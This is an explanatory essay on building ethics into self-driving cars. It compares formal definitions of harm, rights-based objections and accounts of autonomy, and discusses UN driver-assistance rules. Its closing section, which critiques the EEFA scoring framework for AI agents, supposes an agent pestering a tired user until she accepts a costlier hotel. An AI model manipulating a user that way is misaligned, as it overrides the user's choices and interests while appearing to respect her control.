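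Dennis and Fisher describe ETHAN, an earlier system for unmanned aircraft that avoided both of the faults in the child and bale scenes. It treats "do not collide with people" and "do not collide with aircraft" as separate features and ranks plans by the principles they violate. Its developers used model checking, which exhaustively searches a program's possible behaviours, to verify that ETHAN chose a plan violating a principle only when every other option was worse. The check uses ETHAN's own ranking to decide which options are worse, so a bad ranking would also pass. But GenEth's rule would have failed the check on the child scene, because it permits the worse action there when a better one is available.

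### What people would reject

The claim that most people would reject running over a pedestrian to save a car from a bale of hay is empirical, and there is some closely related evidence.

The largest source is the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which Edmond Awad and colleagues asked more than two million people what a self-driving car should do when someone is bound to die. One of the strongest preferences they found was for sparing humans over animals. *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (2018) contrasts the Moral Machine, which collects the judgments of a crowd, with GenEth, which collects those of experts.

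*Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* lists considerations that include the number of lives, the species, age, gender and social value of those at risk, and whether they are passengers, but people never weigh a life against a damaged car in the scenes. Anyone who would spare a person over a dog would presumably also spare a person over a car. That inference is very safe, but the scenes did not test it.

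The experiment has a more serious limitation for real driving. *Social Impact*, a section of an online AI textbook, notes that every outcome in the experiment was certain, whereas a real car has to act on probabilities. The results do not show how much risk to a pedestrian people would accept to avoid certain damage to a vehicle. Presumably they would accept some, since people drive even though driving puts pedestrians at risk.

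Susan Anderson suggests using such surveys to decide what driverless cars should do when someone might die, adopting the majority's view, probably society by society. She credits discussions with Awad for persuading her that the public should have a say. *Social Impact* reports that preferences about gender and social status varied considerably between countries, so the policies could differ a good deal.

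In 2017 the German government's ethics commission on automated driving gave human life top priority in unavoidable hazards, ahead of animals and property. The Autonomous Driving Act of 2021 made this a technical requirement. A vehicle with an autonomous driving function must have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must take their importance into account and rank human life highest.

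The Act also forbids weighing one human life against another by personal characteristics, which rules out several of the preferences the Moral Machine measured, even if a majority holds them. The commission could not agree on a consistent position on whether a car may hit one person to save five, and the legislature left the question open in the Act.

This uncertainty does not affect the bale of hay example. A car that measured harm only as damage to vehicles could not meet the German requirement, because its calculations would not represent human life.

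## What is harm, and can it be defined formally?

A definition of harm that counts only damage to vehicles leaves out injuries to pedestrians. It also includes damage that harms nobody, such as when a manufacturer drives an empty car into a concrete block to test the bumper.

Defining harm as collision also leaves out fear, injuries that appear days later, exposure to risk, and indirect effects, such as when a crash causes a traffic jam that delays somebody else's ambulance. It omits wrongs that leave nobody worse off too, such as taking a neighbour's car without asking and returning it clean with a full tank.

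A longer list of harms would handle some of these. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) sorts more than 66 types of harm into eleven categories. The types include bodily injury, damage to mental health and the loss of individual control and choice. A designer could use such a list to look for omissions. But Khan and Prithula define harm as "any adverse effect or damage", which doesn't settle whether a particular effect was adverse. If a rescuer breaks a woman's arm while pulling her out of a river, it isn't obvious that the rescuer harmed her.

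### Worse off than what?

Philosophers usually define harm by a counterfactual comparison: an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, call this the most widely accepted definition. It correctly implies that the rescuer did not harm the woman, because she would have drowned without the rescue. It also doesn't require a list of harms, since anything that makes a person's life go worse counts.

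The account has trouble with preemption, in which one cause does damage that another would otherwise have done moments later. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the heart attack left him no worse off and, on this account, did him no harm. Similarly, a car that runs over a pedestrian would do no harm if the lorry behind would have hit the same pedestrian a second later, though a court would be unlikely to accept that defence.

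It also does not clearly distinguish harm from a failure to benefit. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so by this standard Batman has harmed him, and a driver who passes a hitchhiker has harmed the hitchhiker.

Some philosophers respond by dropping the comparison. Elizabeth Harman proposed that harming people means causing them pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death. On this account, the heart attack is harmful and Batman does no harm by keeping his golf clubs. But Richens and colleagues point out that a thief who takes half of a lottery winner's prize has surely harmed the winner, even though having half a jackpot is not a bad state.

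Thomas Bontly kept the comparison but changed what is compared. On his account, an event harms someone if it, rather than some alternative event, causes one state of affairs rather than another, and the person is worse off in the state that came about. This leaves open what "causes" means. Bradley abandoned the concept of harm, calling it "a Frankensteinian jumble" that philosophers should replace with better-behaved notions.

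### A definition with causes and a default

Lawmakers have not followed Bradley's advice. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) counted more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the proposal for the EU's AI Act. Their definition is close to Bontly's and adds the missing account of causation.

Some formal definitions of harm use causal models, which consist of variables, such as "Batman has a heart attack" and "Batman dies", and equations for how each variable depends on others. To find out what would have happened in different circumstances, one sets a variable to a chosen value and works out the rest from the equations.

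The simplest test of causation is the but-for test, which asks whether the outcome would have happened without the suspected cause. Batman's heart attack fails this test because the cannonball would have killed him anyway. Beckers and colleagues use a looser test called actual causation, which lets them hold some other variables at their actual values while changing the suspected cause. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, Batman lives, so by this test the heart attack caused his death.

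They then give each outcome a utility between 0 and 1, which represents how well off the person is, and add a default utility as a benchmark. An action harms a person if:

1. the outcome is worse for the person than the default, and
2. the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The harm is "strict" if, in addition, the alternative would not really have left the person even worse off.

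Judged against the default, Batman does not harm Robin by keeping the golf clubs, because Robin has no reason to expect them and the default is therefore life without them. If Robin were Batman's caddy and had received a new set every season for years, the default would include the clubs, and Batman would harm him by keeping them. Beckers and colleagues make the same point about tips. A diner who leaves nothing plausibly harms a waiter in the United States, but not in a country where waiters don't expect tips.

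### The car and the safety fence

In Beckers and colleagues' main example, an automated car on a highway detects a stationary car ahead. It could alert its driver, Bob, but the system allows drivers ten seconds to react and the car would crash in eight. The car steers into the safety fence and injures Bob. Hitting the stationary car would have injured both drivers much more severely.

Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the stationary car. In the equations, his car hits the stationary car only if there is one in the way and the fence has not stopped him first.

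| | Hits the fence | Hits the stationary car | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car steers into the fence, as it did | Yes | No | 0.5 |
| The car does not steer | No | Yes | 0 |
| The car does not steer, but "does not hit the stationary car" stays fixed | No | No | 1 |

On the counterfactual account, the car did not harm Bob, because if it had not steered, his utility would have been 0 instead of 0.5. But the test for actual causation allows a comparison with the bottom row, in which Bob is unhurt, so steering rather than not steering caused his injury. If the default is for Bob to be unhurt, the car harmed him. The harm was not strict, though, because Bob would in fact have been worse off if the car had not steered, and the manufacturer can argue that this justified the harm.

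The bottom row could not have happened, because a car that drives straight at an obstacle does not pass through it. It is there to separate what the fence did to Bob from what it saved him from. Anyone who finds this too artificial will probably prefer the counterfactual account's answer here, but that account also implies that the driver who hit the pedestrian just ahead of the lorry did no harm.

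Bob, however, says that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved into the oncoming lane and back without injury. If the model includes "alert Bob" as a third option and Bob is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him.

Beckers and colleagues leave open who is right, but their model replaces the quarrel about the word "harm" with the narrower questions of whether the car should have had the option of alerting Bob and whether he would have reacted in time. This is an improvement because a court could investigate Bob's reaction times.

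### A default action instead

Richens and colleagues stay closer to the counterfactual account. They choose a default action and compare what happened with what would have happened under it. When there are only a few possible outcomes, their formula for the harm is:

*h* = Σ P(*y*\*) · max(0, *U*(*y*\*) − *U*(*y*))

Here *y* is the actual outcome, *y*\* is an outcome that the default action might have produced, P(*y*\*) is its probability given everything that did happen, and *U* is the person's utility. Because of the "max", a possibility in which the person would have been worse off counts as zero, so it can't cancel out a harm.

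They illustrate it with two drugs for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The gentler drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die of the disease. The riskier drug cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80 patients in 100 survive. But the gentler drug kills no one, whereas half of the patients killed by the riskier drug would have recovered without it. If the default action is to give no treatment, the expected harm is 0 for the gentler drug and 0.1 for the riskier one.

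A system that maximises expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities, ranks these drugs equally. Richens and colleagues prove more generally that the expected utility of an action, minus that of the default, equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. Such a system will therefore accept any amount of extra harm in return for an equal amount of extra benefit. They propose subtracting λ*h* from the utility, where λ sets how strongly the system avoids harm. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole fitted to trial data, they found a dose that cut the expected harm by 90% while reducing the treatment's effect by only 2%.

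They also prove a stronger result about objectives that score only actions and their outcomes, without considering what would have happened otherwise. An action is needlessly harmful if another action offers at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. Under mild conditions, for any such objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes makes a needlessly harmful action optimal for that objective, even if the system retrains after the change.

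The two drugs show roughly why. A designer could penalise deaths that follow the riskier drug, and the system would then choose the gentler one. If the disease changes so that the drugs swap effects, the survival rates are still equal, but the penalty now pushes the system towards the drug that kills people who would otherwise have lived.

This result matters because ordinary machine learning uses objectives of this kind. However, the theorem proves only that a bad change exists, not that one is likely. It also defines harm relative to a chosen default, so the result can be no more convincing than that choice. The remedy requires a causal model good enough to estimate what would have happened to the same person under a different action, which no one ever observes.

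### The argument between the two groups

The two methods can be made to agree on Bob's car. If the default action is to drive on, the formula gives zero harm. If the default is to alert Bob, and he is right about his driving, the harm is 0.5. Richens and colleagues also have a version that leaves out chosen side effects of an action. Leaving out that steering prevented the other collision also gives 0.5, even when the default is to drive on. But the groups have criticised each other's definitions at some length.

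Beckers and colleagues object to defining harm by comparison with a default action. They describe a doctor who follows the clinical guidelines and gives a drug to which the patient has a terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the definition implies that the doctor did no harm, because it compares the doctor's action with itself. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline for comparison, not the morally right thing to do, and that to find out whether the drug is harmful, one should compare it with no treatment. This answers the objection, but the formula is then useful only to someone who already knows which baseline the question requires.

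*Quantifying Harm*, a companion paper by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), makes the same point with the opposite case. If the default is to give no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody causes no harm. A doctor trying only to minimise harm would then withhold the riskier drug, although it saves 30 more patients in every 100.

Richens and colleagues recommend weighing harm against benefit rather than minimising harm alone. Under their rule the riskier drug scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so the rule favours the drug as long as the harm weight λ is below 3. But their aripiprazole example uses weights of 10 and 100, which do little damage there but would leave these patients untreated.

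Beckers and colleagues reach different figures for the two drugs because they take being cured as the default and compare each drug with every alternative. Of the 20% of patients who die after taking the gentler drug, four-fifths would have survived on the riskier one, so the gentler drug harms 16% of patients. The riskier drug harms all 20% who die from it. Richens and colleagues reply that people usually judge a medicine against a placebo, not against whichever drug would have suited each patient best in hindsight. They seem right about how people ordinarily talk about a drug's harms, though a patient whose doctor could have tested for the allergy might prefer Beckers and colleagues' comparison.

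Their best counterexample is a drowning soldier whom an officer on the bank could swim out to save. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays put, and the second sniper kills the soldier. The soldier would have died either way. But actual causation allows us to hold fixed the fact that the first sniper didn't fire, in which case a rescue would have succeeded. The definition therefore wrongly implies that the officer harmed the soldier, even though holding facts fixed in this way gives the right answer about Batman. Requiring strict harm doesn't help, because a rescue attempt would have left the soldier equally dead, not worse off.

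Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is computationally intractable in general, but they expect real cases to involve few variables. That is plausible for a court reconstructing one crash, but much less so for a car choosing from a continuous range of steering angles. For the car, the formula with a default action looks like the better starting point.

### Going round in circles

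Later researchers have both used and criticized these definitions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines an AI system's expected harm relative to a baseline decision, much as Richens and colleagues do. It shows that observers can estimate from data how much harm the system believes its decisions cause.

The attack came from Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, who show that comparing harms in pairs can go round in a circle. They invent three options for patients with latent tuberculosis:

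| Option | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die within a year | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop tuberculosis that resists even strong drugs | 1/2 recover, with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop tuberculosis that resists weak drugs | 1/6 recover, without side effects |

The outcomes, from worst to best, are death, resistance to strong drugs, resistance to weak drugs, latent tuberculosis, recovery with side effects and recovery without them. At least half of the patients would do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two-thirds would do better with no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who switched whenever at least as many patients would gain as lose could go from no treatment to strong antibiotics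 to weak ones, and end up with a treatment that is worse for most patients than no treatment. GenEth's driving rule could fail in much the same way, by permitting a series of switches that leads from braking to running over a child.

Sawant and Stensrud built the example to produce the circle, which depends on two features that a designer can avoid. The comparison counts the patients who lose out but not how much each one loses, and the baseline changes at every step. The formula with a default action measures the size of each loss. If the default stays the same throughout, every option gets a single harm score, so no circle can arise.

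They recommend going back to expected utility, which always ranks options consistently. But it treats the gentler and riskier drugs as equally good, the problem that led people to counterfactual harm. Choosing the utilities also requires judgment. Sawant and Stensrud give two sets of utilities, both with 0 for death and 10 for a full cure, that rank the three tuberculosis options in opposite orders.

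The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil raised another worry with a game of Russian roulette. Suppose the default gun kills one player in six, an alternative gun kills one in seven, and the outcomes of the two guns are independent. Among 42 players, switching to the safer gun would save six who would have died and kill five who would have lived. If harms count twice as heavily as benefits, switching has a harm of 10 and a benefit of 6, so the deadlier gun is preferred.

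Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, defend such rules against the charge of incoherence. They prove that these rankings satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, as long as what is ranked includes what would have happened under every option, not only what did happen. They also argue that the roulette numbers look reasonable in other settings. For example, a judge might refuse to impose cash bail that prevents slightly more rearrests than it causes, because harm done by the state deserves extra weight.

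This defends the mathematics well, but following a consistent rule can still mean picking the deadlier gun. Koch and colleagues accept that a utility function suited to one setting may be nonsensical in another, yet a designer could apply weights chosen for the courtroom to driving without violating any axiom.

### Choices that the formulas leave open

Someone still has to decide whose welfare counts. The calculation for Bob's car omits the driver of the stationary car, even though steering into the fence spared that driver a serious injury. Khan and Prithula also list the dead, animals, crops and institutions as possible victims. Someone must also decide whose opinion of the outcome counts. Beckers and colleagues suggest that, when a parent refuses a child ice cream, it may be right to use the parent's utilities rather than the child's.

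The baseline for measuring harm is just as unsettled. People may agree on every fact about a doctor who ends the life of a patient in great pain, yet disagree about whether the doctor harmed the patient, only because they assume different baselines. On the road, the baseline for a pedestrian could be perfect safety or the risk that an average human driver imposes. A car slightly safer than the average driver harms pedestrians by the first baseline but benefits them by the second.

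Harms to different people also have to be combined somehow. Beckers and colleagues show that simply adding them up can miss how they are distributed. A policy that causes one unit of harm to each of 1,000 people seems much worse if they all belong to one poor minority than if they were picked at random, but the sum is the same. Beckers and colleagues suggest adding a penalty whenever the average harm to an identifiable group exceeds the general average by a set amount. Designers would have to choose the groups, the amount and the penalty.

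Small risks are even harder to handle. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a trip at the speed limit has a one-in-a-million chance of killing the driver, and driving at 80% of the limit halves that chance. If the penalty for death is large enough, the slower speed has higher expected utility and lower expected harm, but most people drive at the limit and want a car that does the same. Beckers and colleagues can match this preference by treating the tiny probabilities as zero.

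Rounding each small risk to zero may describe how drivers think, but it would be a poor way to run a company. A manufacturer whose cars made 100 million such trips should expect about 100 deaths at the speed limit and 50 at the slower speed, and rounding would leave all of those deaths out of the calculation. Beckers and colleagues recognise that policymakers must weigh how people treat risks against how they ought to treat them.

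### The same injury, with and without a wrong

Even a perfect measure of harm would not be enough to determine whether a car acted wrongly, because that also depends on people's rights. Three cars could each break a man's leg in different circumstances. One hits a gunman who is about to shoot its passengers, another hits a bystander while swerving to avoid killing a child, and the third hits a man on a crossing because braking would have delayed it by three seconds.

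The gunman, the bystander and the man at the crossing each suffer a broken leg, so the harm is the same in each case if the default is an unbroken leg. But the gunman has made himself liable to defensive force, so the car does not violate his rights. The bystander has done nothing to lose his rights. Philosophers would say that the car justifiably infringes them, because a broken leg is a lesser evil than a child's death. He still has a strong claim to compensation. The car violates the rights of the man at the crossing because it has no justification for injuring him.

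Adding up harms can't reproduce these distinctions. Many philosophers think it is permissible to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, but wrong to push someone off a footbridge to stop it. Both actions kill one person and save five. If good health is everyone's default, the total harm is one death if somebody acts and five if nobody does, so a machine that minimised the total would push the person. A penalty for harming small groups wouldn't reliably prevent this, since the five are a small group too.

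*Quantifying Harm* gets one such case right. Under its definition, killing a healthy passer-by to give his organs to five dying patients harms only the passer-by, because the patients' default is to remain ill. But this result comes from the choice of default, and the model does not represent the passer-by's right not to be killed.

Rights raise another problem when the decision is "autonomised", meaning that an algorithm rather than a person decides whether and whom to harm. A right not to suffer harm normally goes with somebody else's duty not to cause it, and present-day cars don't understand duties. Judith Thomson argued that something can violate a right without being a moral agent. Jeff McMahan rejected this, arguing that no moral constraint applies to a falling boulder or a charging tiger.

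If McMahan is right and nobody at the manufacturer was at fault, the man on the crossing would seem to be merely unlucky, like the victim of a landslide. That is hard to accept, and it would weaken his claim to compensation. But the problem usually has a simpler answer, because the people who designed the car and put it on the road have duties, including a duty to decide which injuries it must never cause to save a few seconds.

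Rights also explain how the person who borrowed the neighbour's car did something wrong without doing any harm. A car can similarly wrong its driver without harming her. If it takes control from someone who is driving well and gets her home a minute early, she is no worse off, and neither definition counts this as harm unless the utilities include her wish to drive.

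## Is leaving the driver in control the same as respecting autonomy?

Suppose a driver has a stroke and collapses. For the moment her car is in its lane and within the speed limit, and the road ahead is clear. GenEth scores autonomy by who is operating the vehicle, so leaving her in control gets +1 and taking over gets −1. The two actions score the same on everything else.

In the usual order of collision, lane, autonomy, speed and harm, the differentials are (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) for leaving the unconscious woman in control and (0, 0, −2, 0, 0) for taking over. Leaving her in control meets the last clause of the rule, which covers any action that is at most one point worse on lane, autonomy, speed and harm. Taking over meets no clause, so leaving her in control is strictly preferred under the rule.

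Once the car began to drift out of its lane, taking over would score two points better on lane-keeping, so the rule would rank it strictly above leaving her in control. That might be soon enough on a straight, empty road, but it might be too late with a cyclist alongside.

Changing the scores helps less than one might expect:

| Autonomy (leave / take over) | Harm (leave / take over) | What the rule prefers |
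|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 | 0 / 0 | Leave her in control |
| 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Neither |
| +1 / −1 | 0 / +1 | Neither |
| +1 / −1 | −1 / +1 | Take over |

An unconscious driver makes no decision for the car to respect, so an autonomy score of 0 for both actions seems right. But the two actions then tie, because no other score favours taking over. Scoring the danger as imminent harm, as in the last row, gives the right answer, although GenEth's ethicist scored the danger from a driver far over the speed limit as 0.

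Anderson and Anderson's method could expose this fault if someone entered the case of the collapsed driver. It has the same differentials as their case of a driver who steers round an object into a clear lane, but an ethicist would want opposite verdicts. The ethicist could resolve the contradiction by adding a feature for whether the driver can decide anything.

### What autonomy requires besides control

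Autonomy is self-government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes it from freedom, which is the ability to act without constraints. Autonomy concerns whether the desires and values behind an action are really the person's own. By this distinction, GenEth's autonomy feature comes closer to measuring freedom.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg found at least four meanings of "autonomy": the capacity to govern oneself, the condition of actually doing so, a personal ideal, and a set of rights that express one's sovereignty over oneself. A car designer probably needs the last of these. A car that takes over the steering may override a decision that was the driver's to make, even though she remains just as capable of governing herself.

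Most accounts of autonomy require some competence, such as rational thought and self-control. Many also require authenticity, which often means that people can reflect on their desires and endorse them. These accounts also require that other people not manipulate their deliberation. Suppose a driver speeds to the hospital because a passenger has tricked her into believing that her son is there. She is competent and wholeheartedly wants to go, but the passenger has in effect made the decision. GenEth would give the trip the same scores whether or not she had been tricked.

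Philosophers disagree about how much information an autonomous person needs. For example, a driver who wants to obey the law might drive the wrong way down a one-way street, believing it is two-way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), some accounts require people to be responsive to the reasons they actually have. On these accounts, the driver has in one sense not authorised what she is doing, because she doesn't know she is breaking the law. "Coherentist" accounts require only that her motives fit her own point of view, however badly informed. A third group requires her to be able to evaluate her motives by reasoning from her own beliefs, even if they are false.

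A drunk driver fails the competence test for driving, though she may still be able to decide whom to call, since people can be autonomous about one activity and not another. A strict coherentist might call her autonomous if, while drunk, she fully endorses driving home. Other coherentists look at long-term plans, and on their view she is not governing herself when she drives drunk if she has always planned never to do so. Having the car stop her is justified whichever view is right, because she is a danger to other people and autonomy gives nobody a right to injure them.

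Long-term plans matter more when a driver has agreed in advance to be overridden. Suppose a man who knows he drinks too much sets his car to refuse to let him drive at night, whatever he says at the time. The refusal respects his autonomy if his long-term plans represent his point of view, but violates it if his present wishes do. He might also have a good reason to change his mind, such as needing to escape a fire on a night when he is sober. The car would need a way to determine whether he was competent to cancel the agreement, and it could not do this from the position of his hands.

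Some philosophers add that people whose choices are severely limited by others are not autonomous, even if they freely chose that position. This seems too strict for a man who fits an alcohol lock to his own car, but more plausible for a driver whose employer makes permanent remote control a condition of the job.

Because a passenger in a driverless car never holds the controls, GenEth would give every action the same autonomy score, including driving her to the wrong town with the doors locked. She presumably wants to choose the destination and be able to get out. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the terms that an earlier review of 84 AI ethics frameworks grouped under freedom and autonomy. The terms include consent, choice and self-determination, but not "control", and a passenger can have all three without a steering wheel.

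### The patient who refuses treatment

Anderson and Anderson had already framed the question of autonomy better in MedEthEx, their earlier medical program. It dealt with cases where a competent adult refuses a recommended treatment and a health worker can either accept the refusal or try to change the patient's mind. Under the principle the program learned, Sharkey reports, the worker should challenge a decision that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would cause the patient any harm or the loss of a great deal of benefit.

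In this principle, autonomy is a property of the patient's decision. A patient may sign the refusal herself and still not be deciding autonomously, perhaps because a relative has pressured her. The principle also recommends only challenging her decision, which leaves the final choice with her.

The principle would need changes before it could be used in a car. If a driver autonomously decided to keep going towards a pedestrian, the principle would require the car to accept the decision. That makes sense in a hospital, where patients who refuse treatment mostly endanger themselves, but a driver can kill somebody else. A car would need a separate condition for danger to others that applied however autonomous the driver was. It would also need a way to tell whether a decision is fully autonomous, and it would have much less time to do that than a nurse has.

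### Plans that cannot both succeed

GenEth doesn't score a pedestrian's autonomy either, although being run over would stop him from carrying out most of his plans. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) define respect for autonomy in a way that includes pedestrians. They doubt that machines can learn ethics from observation alone, so they start from a principle and use observation to apply it.

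Their principle concerns action plans, which combine an action with the reasons that a person believes justify it. An agent should not adopt a plan that it is rationally bound to regard as incompatible with another person's ethical plan, unless that person has given informed consent. When the car drives itself, the agent is the designer of its software.

Kim and colleagues argue that a reason that justifies an action for one person must justify it for anyone in the same position, so someone who overrides another person's plan endorses others overriding her own plans for the same reasons. They call this a contradiction, because she would be deciding not to do what she has decided to do. That last step is doubtful, because a chess player can think her opponent is justified in blocking her attack and still intend to carry it out.

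The principle does not depend entirely on that argument, and it can be stated precisely. Suppose agent *a* plans to do *A*₁ for reasons *C*₁, and agent *b* plans to do *A*₂ for reasons *C*₂. The first plan is consistent with the second if:

◇ₐ P(*A*₁ ∧ *A*₂) ∨ ¬□ₐ P(*C*₁ ∧ *C*₂)

Here P means "it is physically possible that", ◇ₐ means "*a* can rationally believe that", □ₐ means "rationality requires *a* to believe that", and ¬ means "not". So either *a* can rationally believe that both actions could happen, or *a* can rationally believe that the two sets of reasons could never apply together.

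Kim and colleagues apply this to a pedestrian who dashes in front of a car while another car follows closely behind. If the driver does not brake, she is certain to kill or seriously injure him. If she brakes, the car behind may hit her.

Braking passes the test because the first half of the formula is true. The driver can rationally believe that she could brake and the person behind could still carry out his plans, even if that is unlikely. For not braking, the first half is false if the pedestrian was planning to walk home, because the driver cannot rationally believe that she could keep going and he could still get there. The second half is also false, because his reasons for walking home and her reasons for not braking can apply at the same time. Not braking therefore fails the test, so the driver must brake.

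That verdict is sensible, but the formula bases it on what is possible, regardless of how likely it is. Suppose the vehicle behind is a minibus, and braking has a 99% chance of killing the five people inside. Braking still passes because they could survive, and not braking still fails because the pedestrian's injury is certain. Kim and colleagues have another principle that requires agents to maximise expected utility, but it chooses only among plans that pass the other tests, and here braking is the only one left.

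The formula works better for cases where one person overrides another. In another example, a woman steps into the road to catch a bus, and somebody drags her out of the path of a car she hasn't noticed. She planned to cross only if no traffic was coming, and the rescuer planned to stop her only if some was. Those conditions can't both be met, so the rescuer used force without violating her autonomy.

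The same reasoning would let a car take over from the collapsed driver, as long as she was planning to drive only while conscious. It would also let the car stop the drunk driver, because Kim and colleagues do not count interference with an unethical plan as a violation. The car could override the man who agreed to it as well, because they treat informed consent as making the possibility of interference part of his plan. GenEth would score all three interventions as −1.

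In his contribution to *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2024), Hooker explains that principles of this kind apply to an action together with its rationale. Taking over because the driver is unconscious is a different plan from taking over because the manufacturer thinks its software gives a smoother ride, even if the steering wheel moves the same way.

But somebody has to decide which conditions belong in another person's plan. We can reasonably assume that the woman did not intend to cross in front of a car. A meddler could use the same reasoning to take away a man's pudding, claiming that he intended to eat it only if it was good for him. Kim and colleagues accept that whether coercion violates autonomy can depend on exactly how the plans are formulated. A car can measure the angle of the steering wheel much more easily than it can infer the conditions in its driver's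 plan.

### The case for the cruder measure

Driver control is easy to observe, and drivers can predict what a car will do if its software defines autonomy as driver control. If the car instead intervened whenever its software classified a decision as less than fully autonomous, a driver who was tired or had been crying could not know whether it would let her turn left.

Mistakes would also be common unless the judgment was extremely accurate. Suppose, to invent some figures, that drivers collapse on one trip in a million and the car wrongly classifies a competent driver as incapable on one trip in a thousand. It would then make about a thousand mistaken interventions for every collapse, which might be tolerable if the car only beeped but alarming if it took over the steering.

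There is also a moral reason for caution, because one function of autonomy is to protect people from unchecked paternalism. Partly for this reason, philosophers who define its basic form try to include most adults. Driver control treats every driver as competent, which is wrong about a few but doesn't require the rest to prove their competence.

Who had control also seems to determine who is responsible for an accident. That is a good reason to keep track of control, but it is separate from respecting autonomy, and control determines responsibility less often than it seems to.

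### Meaningful human control

In debates about autonomous weapons, people worried that a machine might do something terrible for which nobody could fairly be blamed. Some responded by demanding "meaningful human control". Santoni de Sio (2016) applies this idea to driving in *Ethics and Self-driving Cars*.

A person's presence is not enough for meaningful control. Someone who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is part of the process but has too little information, or too few options, to direct it. The power to cause an outcome is not enough either if the person lacks the capacity or motivation to use it properly. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so blaming a driver who had none of these would be unfair and might fail in court.

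GenEth counts the collapsed driver as being in control, but she has no meaningful control over the car. If it hits somebody, we cannot blame her just because she was left "in control".

Santoni de Sio argues that people can delegate tasks to a machine and still have meaningful control, as long as the whole system, including the road and the law, responds to the moral and practical reasons of the people who design and use it. He favours a clear division of control between car and driver. The car would drive itself on suitable motorways, where its designers and the road planners would be responsible, and the driver would be in charge everywhere else. Sharing control is riskier because people may trust the system too much, or have too little time to understand the situation when it hands back control.

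A car could therefore be under meaningful human control while its passenger had no say in what it did. The designers' reasons would guide it and the designers would answer for its mistakes, but it could still take the passenger somewhere they did not want to go. Santoni de Sio treats the driver's freedom as a separate question. He assumes that nobody may force her to give up control, though the car may nudge her to.

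### When the driver stops responding

Existing rules for driver-assistance systems handle a driver's collapse better than GenEth's rule does. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, covers systems that help with both steering and speed while the driver supervises. The driver must be able to intervene at any time, and can override the system with the steering, brakes, accelerator or transmission. The system must also check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, their eyes are on the road, or both. If the driver doesn't respond to its warnings, the system must bring the car to a stop.

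This is a sensible limit on driver control, since the driver's actions take priority only while the driver is able to act. But the regulation covers only assistance systems, so it does not require a car to rescue a driver who collapses with the system switched off. According to the regulation, the monitoring also detects only physical signs of disengagement and cannot directly assess cognitive ones, so a drunk driver who stares at the road and grips the wheel could pass.

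The regulation defines "driver disengagement" as the system's determination that the driver is currently unable to perceive, plan or decide safely and to intervene. Taken literally, this means the system can never miss a disengaged driver, because a driver counts as disengaged only if the system determines it. Wallach and colleagues' advice to keep a definition separate from the instrument that measures it would have helped.

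The driver remains responsible throughout, which is becoming harder to justify. In 2026 a UN working party approved changes that let the car begin manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* by ETSC, a European road-safety group. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel on motorways but not elsewhere, and the system checks that they are looking ahead. Norway's representative warned that this may bring assistance too close to automated driving, according to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. A driver can still stop her car from overtaking, but she did not decide to begin the manoeuvre.

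UN regulators have been more cautious about tiredness. GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* (2026) records the unanimous adoption of a regulation on systems that detect signs of fatigue and warn the driver. Like MedEthEx's health worker, such a system challenges a doubtful decision but leaves it with the person who made it. Because a false alarm only irritates the driver, the system can be much less accurate than one that takes control of the car.

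### Autonomy as control over AI agents

Similar measures have appeared for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as managing somebody's email. *EEFA* (Pallikala and Hariprasad, 2026) proposes a framework for scoring how ethically these agents behave. A quarter of the score is for "autonomy preservation", defined as how far the agent respects and maintains the user's capacity to exercise meaningful control. The paper connects this to the human oversight requirements in the EU's AI Act.

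The score measures whether the agent stays within its task, asks for confirmation, lets the user intervene, and refers matters to a person when it should. Raters give each of these four parts 0, 1 or 2, divide the sum by the maximum of 8, and multiply by 10. An agent that asks before deleting a file scores higher than one that deletes it without asking.

This is much richer than GenEth's +1 or −1, and it suits office work, where people mostly want an agent to do what they asked and stop when told. But it still measures control. An agent could pester a tired user until she agreed to a more expensive hotel, ask her to confirm the booking, and score 10 out of 10 for preserving her autonomy. The framework's separate transparency score might be lower if the agent had misled her, but persistence alone might not affect it.

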